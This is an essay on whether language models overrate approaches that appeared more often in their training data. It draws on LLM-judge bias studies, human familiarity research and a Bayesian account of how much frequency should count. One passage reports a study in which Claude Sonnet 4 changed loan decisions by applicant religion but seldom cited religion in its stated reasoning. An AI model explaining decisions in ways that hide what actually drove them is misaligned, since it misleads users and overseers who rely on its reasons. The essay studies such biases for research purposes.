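# Training-data frequency and what language models judge to be promising

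## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

Language models are programs that learn from large collections of text to predict how a text continues. People increasingly use them for advice on choices whose outcome nobody yet knows, such as which software library to build on or which research proposal to fund. The frequency effect is a suspected flaw in that advice, in which a model rates an approach as more promising if it appeared more often in the text the model learned from, even when its merit and all other evidence about it are the same.

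Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two methods of forecasting floods, and both would work equally well if tried. The staff describe the methods in paragraphs of equal length and quality, and ask a model which one to fund. One method's name appears in 10,000 of the model's training documents, and the other's appears in 100. Being common is sometimes a sign of quality, since people tend to drop methods that fail. An unbiased judge would therefore be indifferent or favour the more common method only as much as that sign justifies. The claim holds for this pair if the model consistently picks the more common method and favours it more than that.

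### From text to a rating

Training starts with pretraining. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually follows would get a slightly higher probability next time. Nothing in the procedure marks a sentence as true or a method as good. A name that appears once in each of 10,000 documents has a hundred times as many chances to change the weights as a name that appears once in each of 100. The changes shrink as the model gets better at predicting the name, so the total effect on the weights may not be a hundred times as large.

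Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the process for a family of models whose training data anyone can inspect. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then continued with 100 billion more, selected to improve mathematics, code and question answering. They also removed duplicate documents and repeated some that scored well for quality. The training data therefore differs from the web, and a search engine's hit count is a poor guide to how often something appears in it. For most commercial models, outsiders cannot count this. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists public web text, public and private datasets and synthetic text from other models, and mentions filtering and deduplication, but the mix is proprietary.

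Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. The Olmo 3 developers trained their model first on example answers, then on pairs in which one answer was better than the other, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. Human taste can enter during post-training, for instance when Anthropic has crowd workers choose between answers. A developer can also use such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives answers numerical scores in place of human raters during further training. Post-training may weaken any lean the model acquired in pretraining, or add to it.

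The probabilities remain useful afterwards, because they show how predictable any text is to the model. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10, as though the model had faced ten equally likely continuations each time. Low perplexity, low surprise and high predictability all mean the same thing. Researchers also read perplexity as a gauge of confidence. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models for figures such as the length of a river in three different wordings, and kept the answer with the lowest perplexity as the model's surest estimate.

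### Models as judges

A model judge is a language model asked to score or compare answers, ideas or options. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes judging items singly, in pairs and in lists. The foundation could ask the model to mark each flood method out of ten, or put both methods in one prompt and ask which is better. A slight preference may never show in marks, because they can cluster in a narrow range. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a model's marks for papers were mostly 6 or 7.

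Pairwise comparison makes a model's preference explicit, but the order of the two items can also influence the verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When ties were not allowed, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. Weak models can be even less consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a reversal rate of 76% for Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

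So careful experimenters show every pair twice, once in each order. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, accepted a prediction only if it stayed the same after the swap and counted the rest as wrong. That rule suits their task, where one of the two research ideas did perform better, but it suits the flood methods less well. When two options are equally good, a judge has little basis for choosing, and position may well determine most verdicts. Discarding the pairs whose verdict changes with the order would keep only the strong preferences and make the frequency effect look larger than it is. Averaging over both orders avoids this.

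### The four premises

The claim is really a chain of four.

1. Training leaves a trace in the model of how often an approach appeared.
2. The trace moves the model's ratings of promise.
3. It moves them further than frequency is worth as evidence.
4. The model does not report this when it explains its rating.

The safest of these claims is that training-data frequency leaves a trace in the model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined how models internally connect related terms, such as a musician and an instrument. When the two names had occurred together often enough in the training data, a simple linear formula could usually reproduce the connection. Measurements of how well such formulas fitted then gave rough estimates of how often a term had occurred in training, even for a second model with different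 training data. These estimates were much better than ones based only on the model's word probabilities and accuracy. Recent commercial models show signs of a trace at least in their outputs. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4's recall, the share of the facts sought that it supplied, rose from 0.24 for obscure entities to 0.39 for the best documented.

The trace can change a model's judgements in comparisons of fact. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models at many points during training on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about fifteen times the area, but France has 211.5 million mentions in the data to Brazil's 67.3 million, and early in training a model tends to pick the more frequent name. Later it picks by position in the prompt, and later still, if it learns the task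 at all, by area. The early phase was weaker in small models trained on text in which all names were about equally common, which shows that frequency is one of its causes. Late in training, small models trained on the natural distribution of names were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name.

Other evidence for this premise needs more caution. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions in which every wrong option was more popular than the right one, and found a strong negative correlation between being correct and choosing something popular. The design guarantees much of this correlation, since every mistake is a choice of a more popular option. Comparing accuracy with random and popular wrong options is the better test, and the results are mixed. Llama 3 8B scored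 44.9% with randomly chosen wrong options and 45.5% with popular ones, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 65.1% to 58.7%.

None of this yet concerns judgements of promise. A model can learn the area of Brazil, and then it no longer needs the shortcut. There is no such fact to learn about a method nobody has tried, so the model might still rely on the shortcut, though a funding question normally comes with a description it can reason about. When Wen and colleagues gave a model only the abstracts of related papers, its judgements of promise favoured older ideas, and summaries of the full papers reduced this preference. The preference may reflect frequency, since older ideas have usually had longer to collect mentions, but an idea's age does not establish how often it has been mentioned.

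The premise about excess is harder to establish, because favouring the more common option can be sensible. Larger countries get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model with no other knowledge would do well to guess by frequency. Its reliance on frequency is excessive when it has better information and fails to use it. Lehmann and colleagues built a set of comparisons in which the better-known item was the larger exactly half the time, whatever the order of the names and whether or not the model's own figures were right. Models were still about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was also the better known. This alone does not establish excess, because a model cannot tell that the questions have been balanced. The stronger evidence is that the models would have answered more accurately by following their own figures. Asking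 them to reason step by step made them use those figures more. An equivalent test for promise needs an estimate of how much weight frequency deserves, which a model's rating does not provide.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check whether a model's stated reasoning omits something that influenced its decision. The method is to change one feature of a case, see whether decisions shift systematically, and then check whether the model cites that feature as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence gave the applicant a minority religion, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The paper did not test training-data frequency, which, unlike the applicant's religion, is not in the prompt for the model to cite. If a model writes that a method is "well established",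 it could be honestly appealing to the method's track record or describing the influence of frequency in more respectable terms, and a reader can't tell which from that sentence alone.

### Exposure and its neighbours

Exposure is the number of times a thing occurs in a model's training data, under any of its names. Counting it takes some care because names can be synonymous or ambiguous. Ridge regression, a statistical method, is also called Tikhonov regularization, and "dropout" can mean a technique for training neural networks or a student who leaves school early. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training data, after using another model to remove ambiguous aliases such as "us" for the United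 States.

Popularity is how widely people know or use something. Mozafari and colleagues measured it by Wikipedia page views up to the end of 2024, when the training data stop, because an entity can become famous later (they mention Greenland). The rankings by page views and by exposure had a correlation of 0.76 across all entities, but only 0.10 among the rarest. A narrow range lowers correlations, but new and specialised methods fall in this range, so page views or download counts are a doubtful substitute for their exposure. The researchers also asked the Olmo models which of two entities was more popular, and the answers followed exposure closely. Exposure is a fair guide to that question, so the result is not evidence of bias, and it does not show how the models judge promise.

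Predictability describes a text's wording, while exposure concerns its subject. A proposal for an obscure flood model can be highly predictable if it uses the stock phrases of grant applications, and an oddly written proposal for a famous model can be unpredictable. In people, familiarity is the sense of having encountered something before, and psychologists have found that it influences judgement. Familiarity bias in a model judge is, more narrowly, a tendency to score predictable text higher than its quality warrants. A judge shows this bias if it scores the stock-phrase proposal above a plainer one with the same content, even if the method they describe is uncommon.

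Typicality bias starts with human raters. When two summaries are equally good, a rater may prefer the one that reads more like other summaries, and a reward model trained on those ratings learns the same preference. The frequency effect, by contrast, could come from pretraining alone.

Novelty is how far an idea differs from earlier work, whether or not the idea is good. Forecasting floods from the prices of umbrellas in another country would be novel and almost certainly useless. Promise is how likely an approach is to succeed and how much it would yield, judged before anyone tries it. Merit is how well the approach does when someone tries it. Wen and colleagues separate all three by asking a model which of two ideas will win on more benchmarks (standard tests) and comparing its answer with the published results. Exposure is also harder to count for a new idea, because only the idea's parts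 have any.

### The case of phrenology

Phrenology, the practice of reading character from bumps on the skull, began with the German physician Franz Joseph Gall in the 1790s. One book by its British promoter George Combe sold more than 200,000 copies, and an American journal about it ran from 1838 to 1911. As far as measurement can show, phrenology has almost no merit. *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* (Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi, 2018) used brain scans of 5,724 people to compare the local curvature of the scalp with stand-ins for Gall's mental faculties, such as word fluency for verbal memory, and found no significant or meaningful effects.

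The claim can only be that a model rates an idea higher when it appears more often in the training data, other things being equal. Without that condition, phrenology would be a counterexample. It presumably appears in the training data far more often than most sound but specialised methods in psychology, yet it would be very surprising if a model recommended it over them. The right comparison for phrenology is an equally worthless system of character reading that few people ever wrote about. Both should get very low ratings, but the claim implies that phrenology's would be slightly higher.

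Even that comparison is confounded, because most modern writing about phrenology says that it does not work. Each such document increases a model's exposure to phrenology but also gives the model a reason to rate it lower. Favourable mentions therefore have to be counted separately from mere mentions. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that continued training on repeated false statements shifted what models internally represented as true. Because that training data repeated assertions, the result does not show what repeating a name alone would do.

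Sorting mentions by tone is not enough either. Phrenology has many favourable mentions from the decades when respectable people believed in it, and a sensible judge discounts them because of what was learned later. Two methods can also receive the same share of praise but have different amounts of evidence behind them. If nine in ten documents recommend each of the flood methods, the common one has 9,000 recommendations and the rare one has 90. A judge should count the 9,000 as more evidence if they come from people who tried the method independently. If they are all copies of one press release, they should count about as much as that one release.

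## How familiarity sways people's judgement of worth

People may show something like the frequency effect too. Someone who keeps hearing the name of a flood method may come to think well of it without learning anything about how it performs. Psychologists have studied this possibility for decades, mostly with words, names and trivia. In their best-known findings, people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which can mislead them (availability), like things more after repeated exposure (mere exposure), and believe statements more after hearing them repeatedly (illusory truth). One proposed explanation for some of these effects is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. Far fewer experiments have tested judgements of anything like promise.

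### Availability

In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often estimate how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this the availability heuristic. For instance, a person might guess the local divorce rate by thinking of divorced acquaintances. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

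In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often as the third letter, but people can think of words much more easily by their first letter. Of the 152 people, 105 chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate for every letter was that it appeared first twice as often as third. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

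In another experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to very famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and twenty to less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who judged which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly chose the one with the more famous names. Other listeners, asked to recall the names, wrote down on average 12.3 of the very famous ones and 8.4 of the others. The names' existing fame influenced how people judged the list, and exposure in training might similarly influence how a model judges a case it is given. However, the listeners were only estimating a number, so the experiment didn't test whether fame affects judgements of worth.

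What people hear and read about can have a similar influence. *Availability*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences about the availability heuristic, describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people thought that homicide killed more people than suicide, though suicide was twice as common. An obvious explanation is that people talk more about murders. A language model is in a similar position because it learns about causes of death from what people write.

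People can rely on availability without recalling particular examples. Repetition strengthens the association between two things, so a person can take a strong association as a sign that the two have often occurred together. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a recording of twenty word pairs, each played two or three times. Half the pairs were related, such as knife and fork, and half were not, such as head and fork. The 68 people who judged frequency thought the related pairs had occurred more often than unrelated pairs repeated equally often. They also noticed the real repetitions, but associations from outside the experiment added to their estimates.

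### How much comes to mind, and how easily

The experiment with famous names is ambiguous. Listeners could recall more of the famous names, so they may have judged by how many they remembered rather than by how easily the names came to mind. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) tried to separate the two explanations in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*. They asked 40 students to describe either 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively, or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Twelve examples are more evidence than six, but they are hard to recall. In pretests, most people could easily think of eight or nine but struggled to get past ten.

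Students who recalled six occasions when they had been assertive rated their assertiveness at 6.3 on a ten-point scale, while those who recalled twelve rated it at 5.2. The pattern was reversed for students who recalled unassertive behaviour, who rated their assertiveness at 5.2 after six occasions and 6.2 after twelve. The students who recalled twelve occasions seem to have reasoned that behaviour so hard to remember could not be typical of them. The result fell just short of statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern, and that result was significant. The researchers also checked a sample of the lists and found no sign that students had padded the longer ones with weak examples.

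In the third experiment, 78 students listened to meditation music while they recalled the occasions, and the experimenters told them that it helped people remember certain kinds of experience. Some students could therefore attribute the ease or difficulty of recall to the music. Their ratings followed the number of examples, averaging 3.9 after six assertive occasions and 4.8 after twelve, on a nine-point scale. Students whose experience the music could not explain averaged 5.6 and 4.5. If the result is right, people treat ease as evidence and discount it when they think it has an irrelevant cause.

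Later work casts doubt on the result. In *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect on average. Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones, could account for up to a third of it. Even in studies close to the original design, the feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of the total effect. Some of the rest may arise because people who search for twelve examples also think of more counterexamples. Studies that altered the design often found smaller or reversed effects, and in two early papers the effect reversed for people to whom the topic mattered personally.

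*Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a Replication Index blog post, reanalysed the same data and reached a harsher conclusion. Seven of the data points came from samples of fewer than ten people, and the original analysis gave them as much weight as large studies. When the reanalysis weighted studies by size and corrected for publication bias, the average effect was practically zero. The post also examined 128 published tests, and 83% had significant results. A statistical model of those results estimated that the figure would have been about 8% if researchers had published every test they ran.

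The direct replications support the harsher view. According to Replication Index, Yeager and colleagues failed to reproduce the assertiveness result with 1,323 people in a nationally representative sample. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer also failed to reproduce it, with 661 people. Before that, they had run three studies of eyewitnesses in which ease had no effect on confidence. In three of their four studies, participants found the task harder when it was meant to be, but their judgements did not change. So the original assertiveness effect is probably absent or very small. The experiments with letters and famous names do not depend on this effect, since people could have made the same mistakes by relying on what they managed to recall.

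Judgements of promise may be an exception. Some of the stronger results that Replication Index identified came from questions on which people had little to go on, such as how expensive a shop is. Judging a method that nobody has tried is more like judging a shop, about which people may have no opinion, than judging their own assertiveness, about which they have firm opinions. But the post picked out these studies after their results were known, so this is more a suggestion for new experiments than a finding.

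### Mere exposure

Zajonc (1965) proposed in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* that encountering something repeatedly improves a person's attitude to it. The exposure is "mere" because the person only has to perceive the thing, not learn about it. Some of his evidence was correlational. Words with pleasant meanings tend to occur more often than words with unpleasant ones, and people tend to have better opinions of things whose names are common. Neither correlation establishes that exposure is the cause, because people may write more about what they like.

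The experiments avoid this problem by controlling the number of exposures. In experiments Zajonc published in 1968, participants saw nonsense words they believed were Turkish, or invented characters that resembled Chinese ones. Each item appeared up to 25 times. Participants then guessed how good or bad each item's meaning was, and on average they guessed better meanings for items they had seen more often. The items had no meaning to learn, so the repetition itself must have caused the difference.

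The first few encounters with something have the largest influence on how much people like it, and later ones add progressively less, according to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*. Montoya and colleagues found in a 2017 meta-analysis that liking rises at first and then falls as exposures continue. If language models followed the human curve, the method with 10,000 mentions might have little advantage over the one with 100, or even a disadvantage. Whether they do is very uncertain, since the human experiments used dozens of exposures at most and usually took place within an hour.

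Psychologists still disagree about why exposure increases liking. People may find a familiar thing easier to process and mistake that ease for liking, or they may feel less uncertain about something that has not harmed them. They may also assume that other people approve of the things they encounter often. Zajonc (2001) argued that neither ease of processing nor recognition could explain the effect, which appears in several species and even when people are unaware of what they have seen.

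### Illusory truth and fluency

Repetition can also make a claim more believable. For *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate their confidence that each of 60 claims was true or false, in three sessions held two weeks apart. The claims covered subjects such as politics, sport and the arts, and were plausible but obscure enough that few students would know the answer. Some claims appeared in every session and others in only one. Over the sessions, students rated the repeated claims as more likely to be true, whether or not they were, while ratings of the other claims stayed the same.

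Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. It has held up much better than the ease-of-recall effect, and a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found a medium-sized effect. It is also more relevant to judgements of promise, because "this method forecasts floods well" is a plausible statement that most readers cannot check. But the students, like the models in *Layer of Truth*, were shown complete claims rather than just a name.

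A common explanation is that a sentence is easier to read the second time, and readers may take this fluency as a sign that it is true. To test this, researchers have to vary how easy statements are to read without repeating them. Reber and Schwarz did this in 1999 by printing statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements to be true somewhat more often.

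People can also mistake the source of a feeling of familiarity. Schwarz and colleagues describe a 1981 memory experiment by Jacoby and Dallas, in which participants tried to identify words they had seen earlier in the session. They recognised rare words accurately but wrongly "recognised" many common ones, apparently because a lifetime of exposure to those words felt like a recent encounter. Familiarity and fluency can still be useful cues when the things people meet often really are better or more likely to be true, but they mislead people when they have some other cause.

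### Judging new ideas

The best evidence on how familiarity affects people's judgement of a proposal's promise comes from a grant competition at an American medical school, which Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) describe in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. The competition received 150 short proposals for research on endocrine (hormone system) disease. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which produced 2,130 scores. The scientists scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on patients, care or research, without knowing who had written it.

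To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, about twelve on average. The researchers then calculated what share of the possible keyword pairs in each proposal had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers. A proposal made entirely of familiar parts could count as highly novel if nobody had combined them before.

The most novel proposals scored poorly. Boudreau and colleagues fitted a linear model to 689 scores of proposals from within the university, adjusting for features such as the proposal's length and its author's publication record. The model's estimate for the most novel proposal was 2.67 points lower than for the least novel one. This linear estimate is misleading, though, because scores rose with novelty at the lower end and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. The scientists seem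 to have preferred some novelty, but not too much.

This is limited evidence for a human frequency effect. The measure treats a pair of keywords that appeared together once the same as a pair that appeared together ten thousand times, so it can show a penalty for new combinations but not whether scores keep rising as combinations become more common. The researchers also didn't know how good the proposals were. They favour the explanation that experts misjudge ideas outside their existing knowledge, but concede that highly novel research may have worse prospects on average, in which case the low scores would be justified.

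Scientists in the experiment also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, which simple familiarity cannot explain. The nearest evaluators scored proposals about a point lower than the most distant ones did. Because the researchers had assigned proposals at random, this difference is a causal effect of the evaluator's expertise. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more of a proposal's faults. Something similar could happen with a language model. If its training data include 10,000 documents about a flood method, they probably also include more about the method's failures, which could lower the model's rating even as the familiar name raised it.

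Greul, Schweisfurth and Raasch (2023), in *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?*, distinguish an idea's novelty to a field or company from its novelty to the person judging it. In their first study, 210 employees of a large car maker rated ten ideas of about fifty words each and reported how familiar each idea was. After allowing for some ideas being better than others and some employees being more generous, each extra point of familiarity on a five-point scale went with a rating about 0.2 points higher. But an employee might also remember an idea because they liked it, or call it familiar because it makes sense.

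The employees then rated one of the ten ideas a second time. Its average value on the same scale rose from 2.59 to 3.57, a large change for a single repetition. But without a control group, we can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of reading nine other ideas or of seeing this idea singled out.

Their third study avoids most of these problems. In a laboratory, 285 students each read an idea about bicycles without having to do anything with it. After three short distracting tasks, each student rated either the same idea or a different one. The researchers had used other students' ratings to adjust the ideas beforehand until they seemed about equally valuable. Students who had already read the idea rated it 0.44 points higher on a seven-point scale. The researchers assigned students to the two groups at random, so the earlier reading caused the difference unless the result is a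 fluke (p = 0.02).

This experiment is the closest human counterpart of the frequency effect, because people rated an idea better after encountering it once before, even though that encounter gave no evidence of its merit. But reading an idea twice also gives people more time to understand it, and a good idea may take a second reading to appreciate. Greul and colleagues did not measure whether the effect came from fluency, reduced uncertainty or something else. The students rated whether they agreed with an idea and thought it valuable and worth implementing, which is close to judging its promise but is not an estimate of how likely it is to succeed. The experiment also compared only one earlier encounter with none. Among the car maker's employees, each further step in reported familiarity made less difference than the one before.

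### What might carry over to a language model

Association strength is the easiest of these mechanisms to transfer to language models, because it requires no conscious experience. In Tversky and Kahneman's account, repetition strengthens an association, and a judge uses the strength of that association in place of what it was asked to estimate. Work by Merullo and colleagues on related names indicates that pretraining does strengthen associations. Whether models use these associations when they judge promise is an open question. The experiment with word pairs also suggests a complication, since associations can come from somewhere other than the evidence at hand. For example, a model may associate "robust regression", a family of statistical methods, with reliability partly because "robust" is a word of praise, whatever the methods' record.

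For a language model, predictability is a reasonable counterpart to fluency, and perplexity measures it. Text that a model has often seen becomes more predictable to it, just as a repeated statement becomes easier for a person to read. However, a standard language model does essentially the same amount of computation for an expected word as for a surprising one, so predictable text is not easier for it to process. An experimenter can still test whether predictability affects a model's rating of a proposal by varying the wording while keeping the content fixed. If the rating changes, the cause may not be anything like fluency, because the model could have learned the preference in post-training from human raters who prefer conventional text.

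It is harder to justify saying that models have a feeling of ease. A researcher could repeat the assertiveness experiment by asking a model to list six or twelve strengths of a flood method and then rate it. If listing twelve led to a lower rating, weak entries near the end could explain the drop, because the list would be part of the text the model was responding to. The model might also have learned from human writing that people who struggle to find reasons usually have a poor case. To attribute the result to ease, the researcher would need separate evidence of an internal signal of difficulty, and would have to show that changing the signal changes the rating. The case that ease explains the effect in people is now weak, so there is little reason to assume it does in models.

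A high rating doesn't show that a model likes something, because the model may be repeating the opinions of the people who wrote its training text. If people write more about things they like, which would fit Zajonc's correlations, common names will tend to appear in more favourable text. A model that learns from that text will rate those names higher even if repetition alone has no effect on it. To test the effect of repetition, as Zajonc's experiments did, researchers could add neutral mentions of an unfamiliar name to the training data and see whether the model's ratings of it rise.

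## When being common is good evidence of merit

There is a good reason for a judge to favour common methods. People tend to keep using methods that work, and they write about them when they publish results, teach, or adapt the methods to new problems. When a method fails, most people move on and write little about it. Over time, better methods should therefore have more text written about them, so how common a method is gives the judge some evidence of its merit.

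The case for treating frequency as evidence of merit is strongest for methods that people have already used somewhere. Nobody has had a chance to try an entirely new idea and drop it, so its mentions can't reflect a record of success. Many real options fall between the two, such as a flood method that has worked well on other rivers but is untested on the one in question.

### What a familiar name is worth

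Psychologists have measured how well familiarity works as a guide, mostly with questions about size. Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), proposed that people follow a rule called the recognition heuristic, by which someone who recognises only one of two things infers that it ranks higher on whatever the question is about. An American who has heard of Munich but not of Bielefeld would conclude that Munich is larger.

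The rule works if larger cities appear in the news more often and people are more likely to recognise names that appear more often. To check, the researchers counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles that mentioned each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked 67 Chicago residents which ones they had heard of. The number of articles correlated with population at 0.70 and with recognition at 0.79, and recognition correlated with population at 0.60. Where news coverage didn't match size, as with Essen and Dortmund, which are large but got little coverage, recognition tended to follow coverage.

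In the corresponding chain for a language model, a method's merit affects how often it is mentioned, and those mentions leave a trace in the model. There is good evidence that public attention leaves a trace. Abdallah and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.70 across 22 models between the probability a model gives to a name and its Wikipedia page views, and Mozafari and colleagues found that page views also track exposure. But the defence depends on the link from merit to mentions, which is much harder to measure because few methods have an agreed score as easy to look up as a city's population.

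Pachur, Todd and colleagues (2011) conclude in their review, *The recognition heuristic*, that recognition is often a valid cue. Its validity varies a lot. Goldstein and Gigerenzer calculated how often the recognised item in a pair ranked higher, using the names that 20 Berlin residents recognised. The proportion was 0.95 for the largest Indian cities, 0.85 for the highest mountains and 0.64 for the largest seas, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

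Forecasts are closer to judgements of promise. Goldstein and Gigerenzer describe a study by Ayton and Önkal in which 50 Turkish students who knew little about English football predicted the results of 32 cup matches. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for 54 British students. When only one team was at all familiar to the Turkish students, they picked it 95% of the time. Familiarity probably helped because successful teams get more coverage, and the defence relies on this mechanism.

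A large language model has probably seen the name of almost any method a user might ask about, so when it compares two methods, it has usually seen both, but one more often. In *Fluency Heuristic*, Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008) studied a similar case in people, who may recognise two names but retrieve one faster. They timed 160 students indicating whether they had heard of cities, companies, musicians, athletes and billionaires. The name that students recognised faster ranked higher in 58% of pairs for companies and musicians, and in 66% for cities. This was better than chance, but in all five categories, whether students recognised a name was a better guide than how quickly they did. This is probably because recognised names are already the more prominent ones, so they span a narrower range. Larger differences in speed were more reliable, which suggests that 10,000 mentions against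 100 is better evidence than 10,000 against 8,000.

Familiarity also influences people when it has nothing to do with the question. In another experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, 50 students counted the syllables in some city names and later judged those cities to be the larger in 55% of pairs. Goldstein and Gigerenzer repeatedly showed 16 residents of Munich the names of American cities over four weeks. By the last session, participants chose cities they knew only from the experiment over new ones 74% of the time. On questions repeated from the first session, their accuracy fell from 74.8% to 71.3%.

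Critics doubt that recognition decides people's answers. Pohl (2011), in *On the use of recognition in inferential decision making*, points out that people usually know other things about a city they recognise, and that this knowledge tends to favour the same answer. He also cites estimates that people very rarely rely on fluency alone. The same problem arises with models, since a model that picks the flood method with 10,000 mentions may have learned something useful from those documents. People can also set recognition aside when they know where it comes from. For example, most people have heard of Chernobyl because of the nuclear accident, which doesn't suggest that it is a large city.

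Pohl adds that the value of recognition depends on which items are compared. The twenty largest Italian cities would give a different figure from the next twenty. *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* (2022) questions whether findings about city sizes apply to novel situations with much deeper uncertainty. This is a serious objection for judgements of promise. The studies show that frequency can be good evidence, but we can't infer from them how good it is for flood methods.

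### How large a gap is fair

If we did know how often good and bad methods become common, Bayes' rule would tell us how much weight frequency deserves. Suppose that 30% of flood methods work, and that 60% of those become common, against 20% of the methods that fail. Out of 100 methods, 30 work and 18 of these become common, while 70 fail and 14 of these become common. The chance that a common method works is therefore

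P(works | common) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56.

Of the 68 rare methods, 12 work, so a rare method has about a 0.18 chance of working. A judge that knew only that one method was common and another rare would be right to rate the common one three times as likely to work.

Now suppose both methods go through a trial that a working method passes 95% of the time and a failing one passes 5% of the time. If both pass this trial and then a second, independent one, the chances change as follows.

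| Evidence | Common method works | Rare method works |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency only | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| One passed trial | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Two passed trials | 0.998 | 0.987 |

Once the common method and the rare one have both passed the same two trials, the fair gap between them shrinks from nearly 0.4 to about 0.01, because frequency adds little to direct evidence of merit. A judge that still rates the common method well above the rare one is biased, because it gives frequency too much weight.

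The criterion works only if the trials point clearly in one direction and the judge believes the results. If both methods pass one trial and fail another, the results cancel out and the fair gap returns to its original size. And while a persistent gap is a sign of bias, a shrinking gap doesn't prove that a judge is fair. In this example, being common multiplies the odds that a method works by six. A judge that multiplied them by sixty would start with 0.93 for the common method and 0.18 for the rare one, far too wide a gap. After two passed trials, its gap would also be only about 0.01, so the criterion would miss its bias.

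Asking for probabilities also helps, because a choice between two options can stay the same when confidence changes. Goldstein and Gigerenzer taught 21 American students that German cities with a major-league football team tend to be larger. The students then compared cities they had never heard of with cities they recognised but had just learned had no team. They chose the recognised city in 92% of cases. On its own, what they had been taught gave the unrecognised city only about a 56% chance of being larger. When similar students recognised just one of two cities, that city was larger about 80% of the time. If the two cues are independent, combining them still gives the recognised city about a 76% chance of being larger. The students could therefore have taken the football evidence fully into account and still made the same choices.

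The invented figures probably overstate how well frequency indicates merit. Under them, when exactly one of a common and a rare method works, it is the common one in six cases out of seven, or 86%. That is similar to the figure for recognition with mountains, and well above the 58% to 66% that Hertwig and colleagues found for fluency. If 45% of working methods and 35% of failing ones became common, the figure would be about 60%. A common method would then have a 0.36 chance of working and a rare one 0.27, so the justified gap between them would be fairly small even before any trials.

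There is some evidence that larger models rely less on shortcuts when they have better information. In the comparisons of rivers, cities and so on by Lehmann and colleagues, models with 32 billion parameters (weights) tended to follow their own figures when those figures were more accurate, and to fall back on cues such as popularity when they were not. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not switch in this way. The larger models' behaviour roughly meets the criterion, although popularity still had some influence on models of every size. The study also tested models on knowledge they already had, and they might treat trial results in a prompt differently.

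### Why frequency and merit come apart

In the worked example, frequency is evidence of merit only because working methods become common more often than failing ones. If 40% of failing methods became common instead of 20%, a common method would have a 0.39 chance of working and a rare one 0.22. At 60%, both would have a 0.30 chance, and frequency would be no evidence of merit. So anything that spreads methods regardless of their merit makes frequency weaker evidence.

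A method can have more mentions just because it is older. At 500 mentions a year, a method would reach 100 mentions in about ten weeks and 10,000 in twenty years, so the foundation's two methods might differ only in when they came out. An old method that people still use has survived more chances to fail, which is some evidence of merit. But mentions per year would be a better guide than the total.

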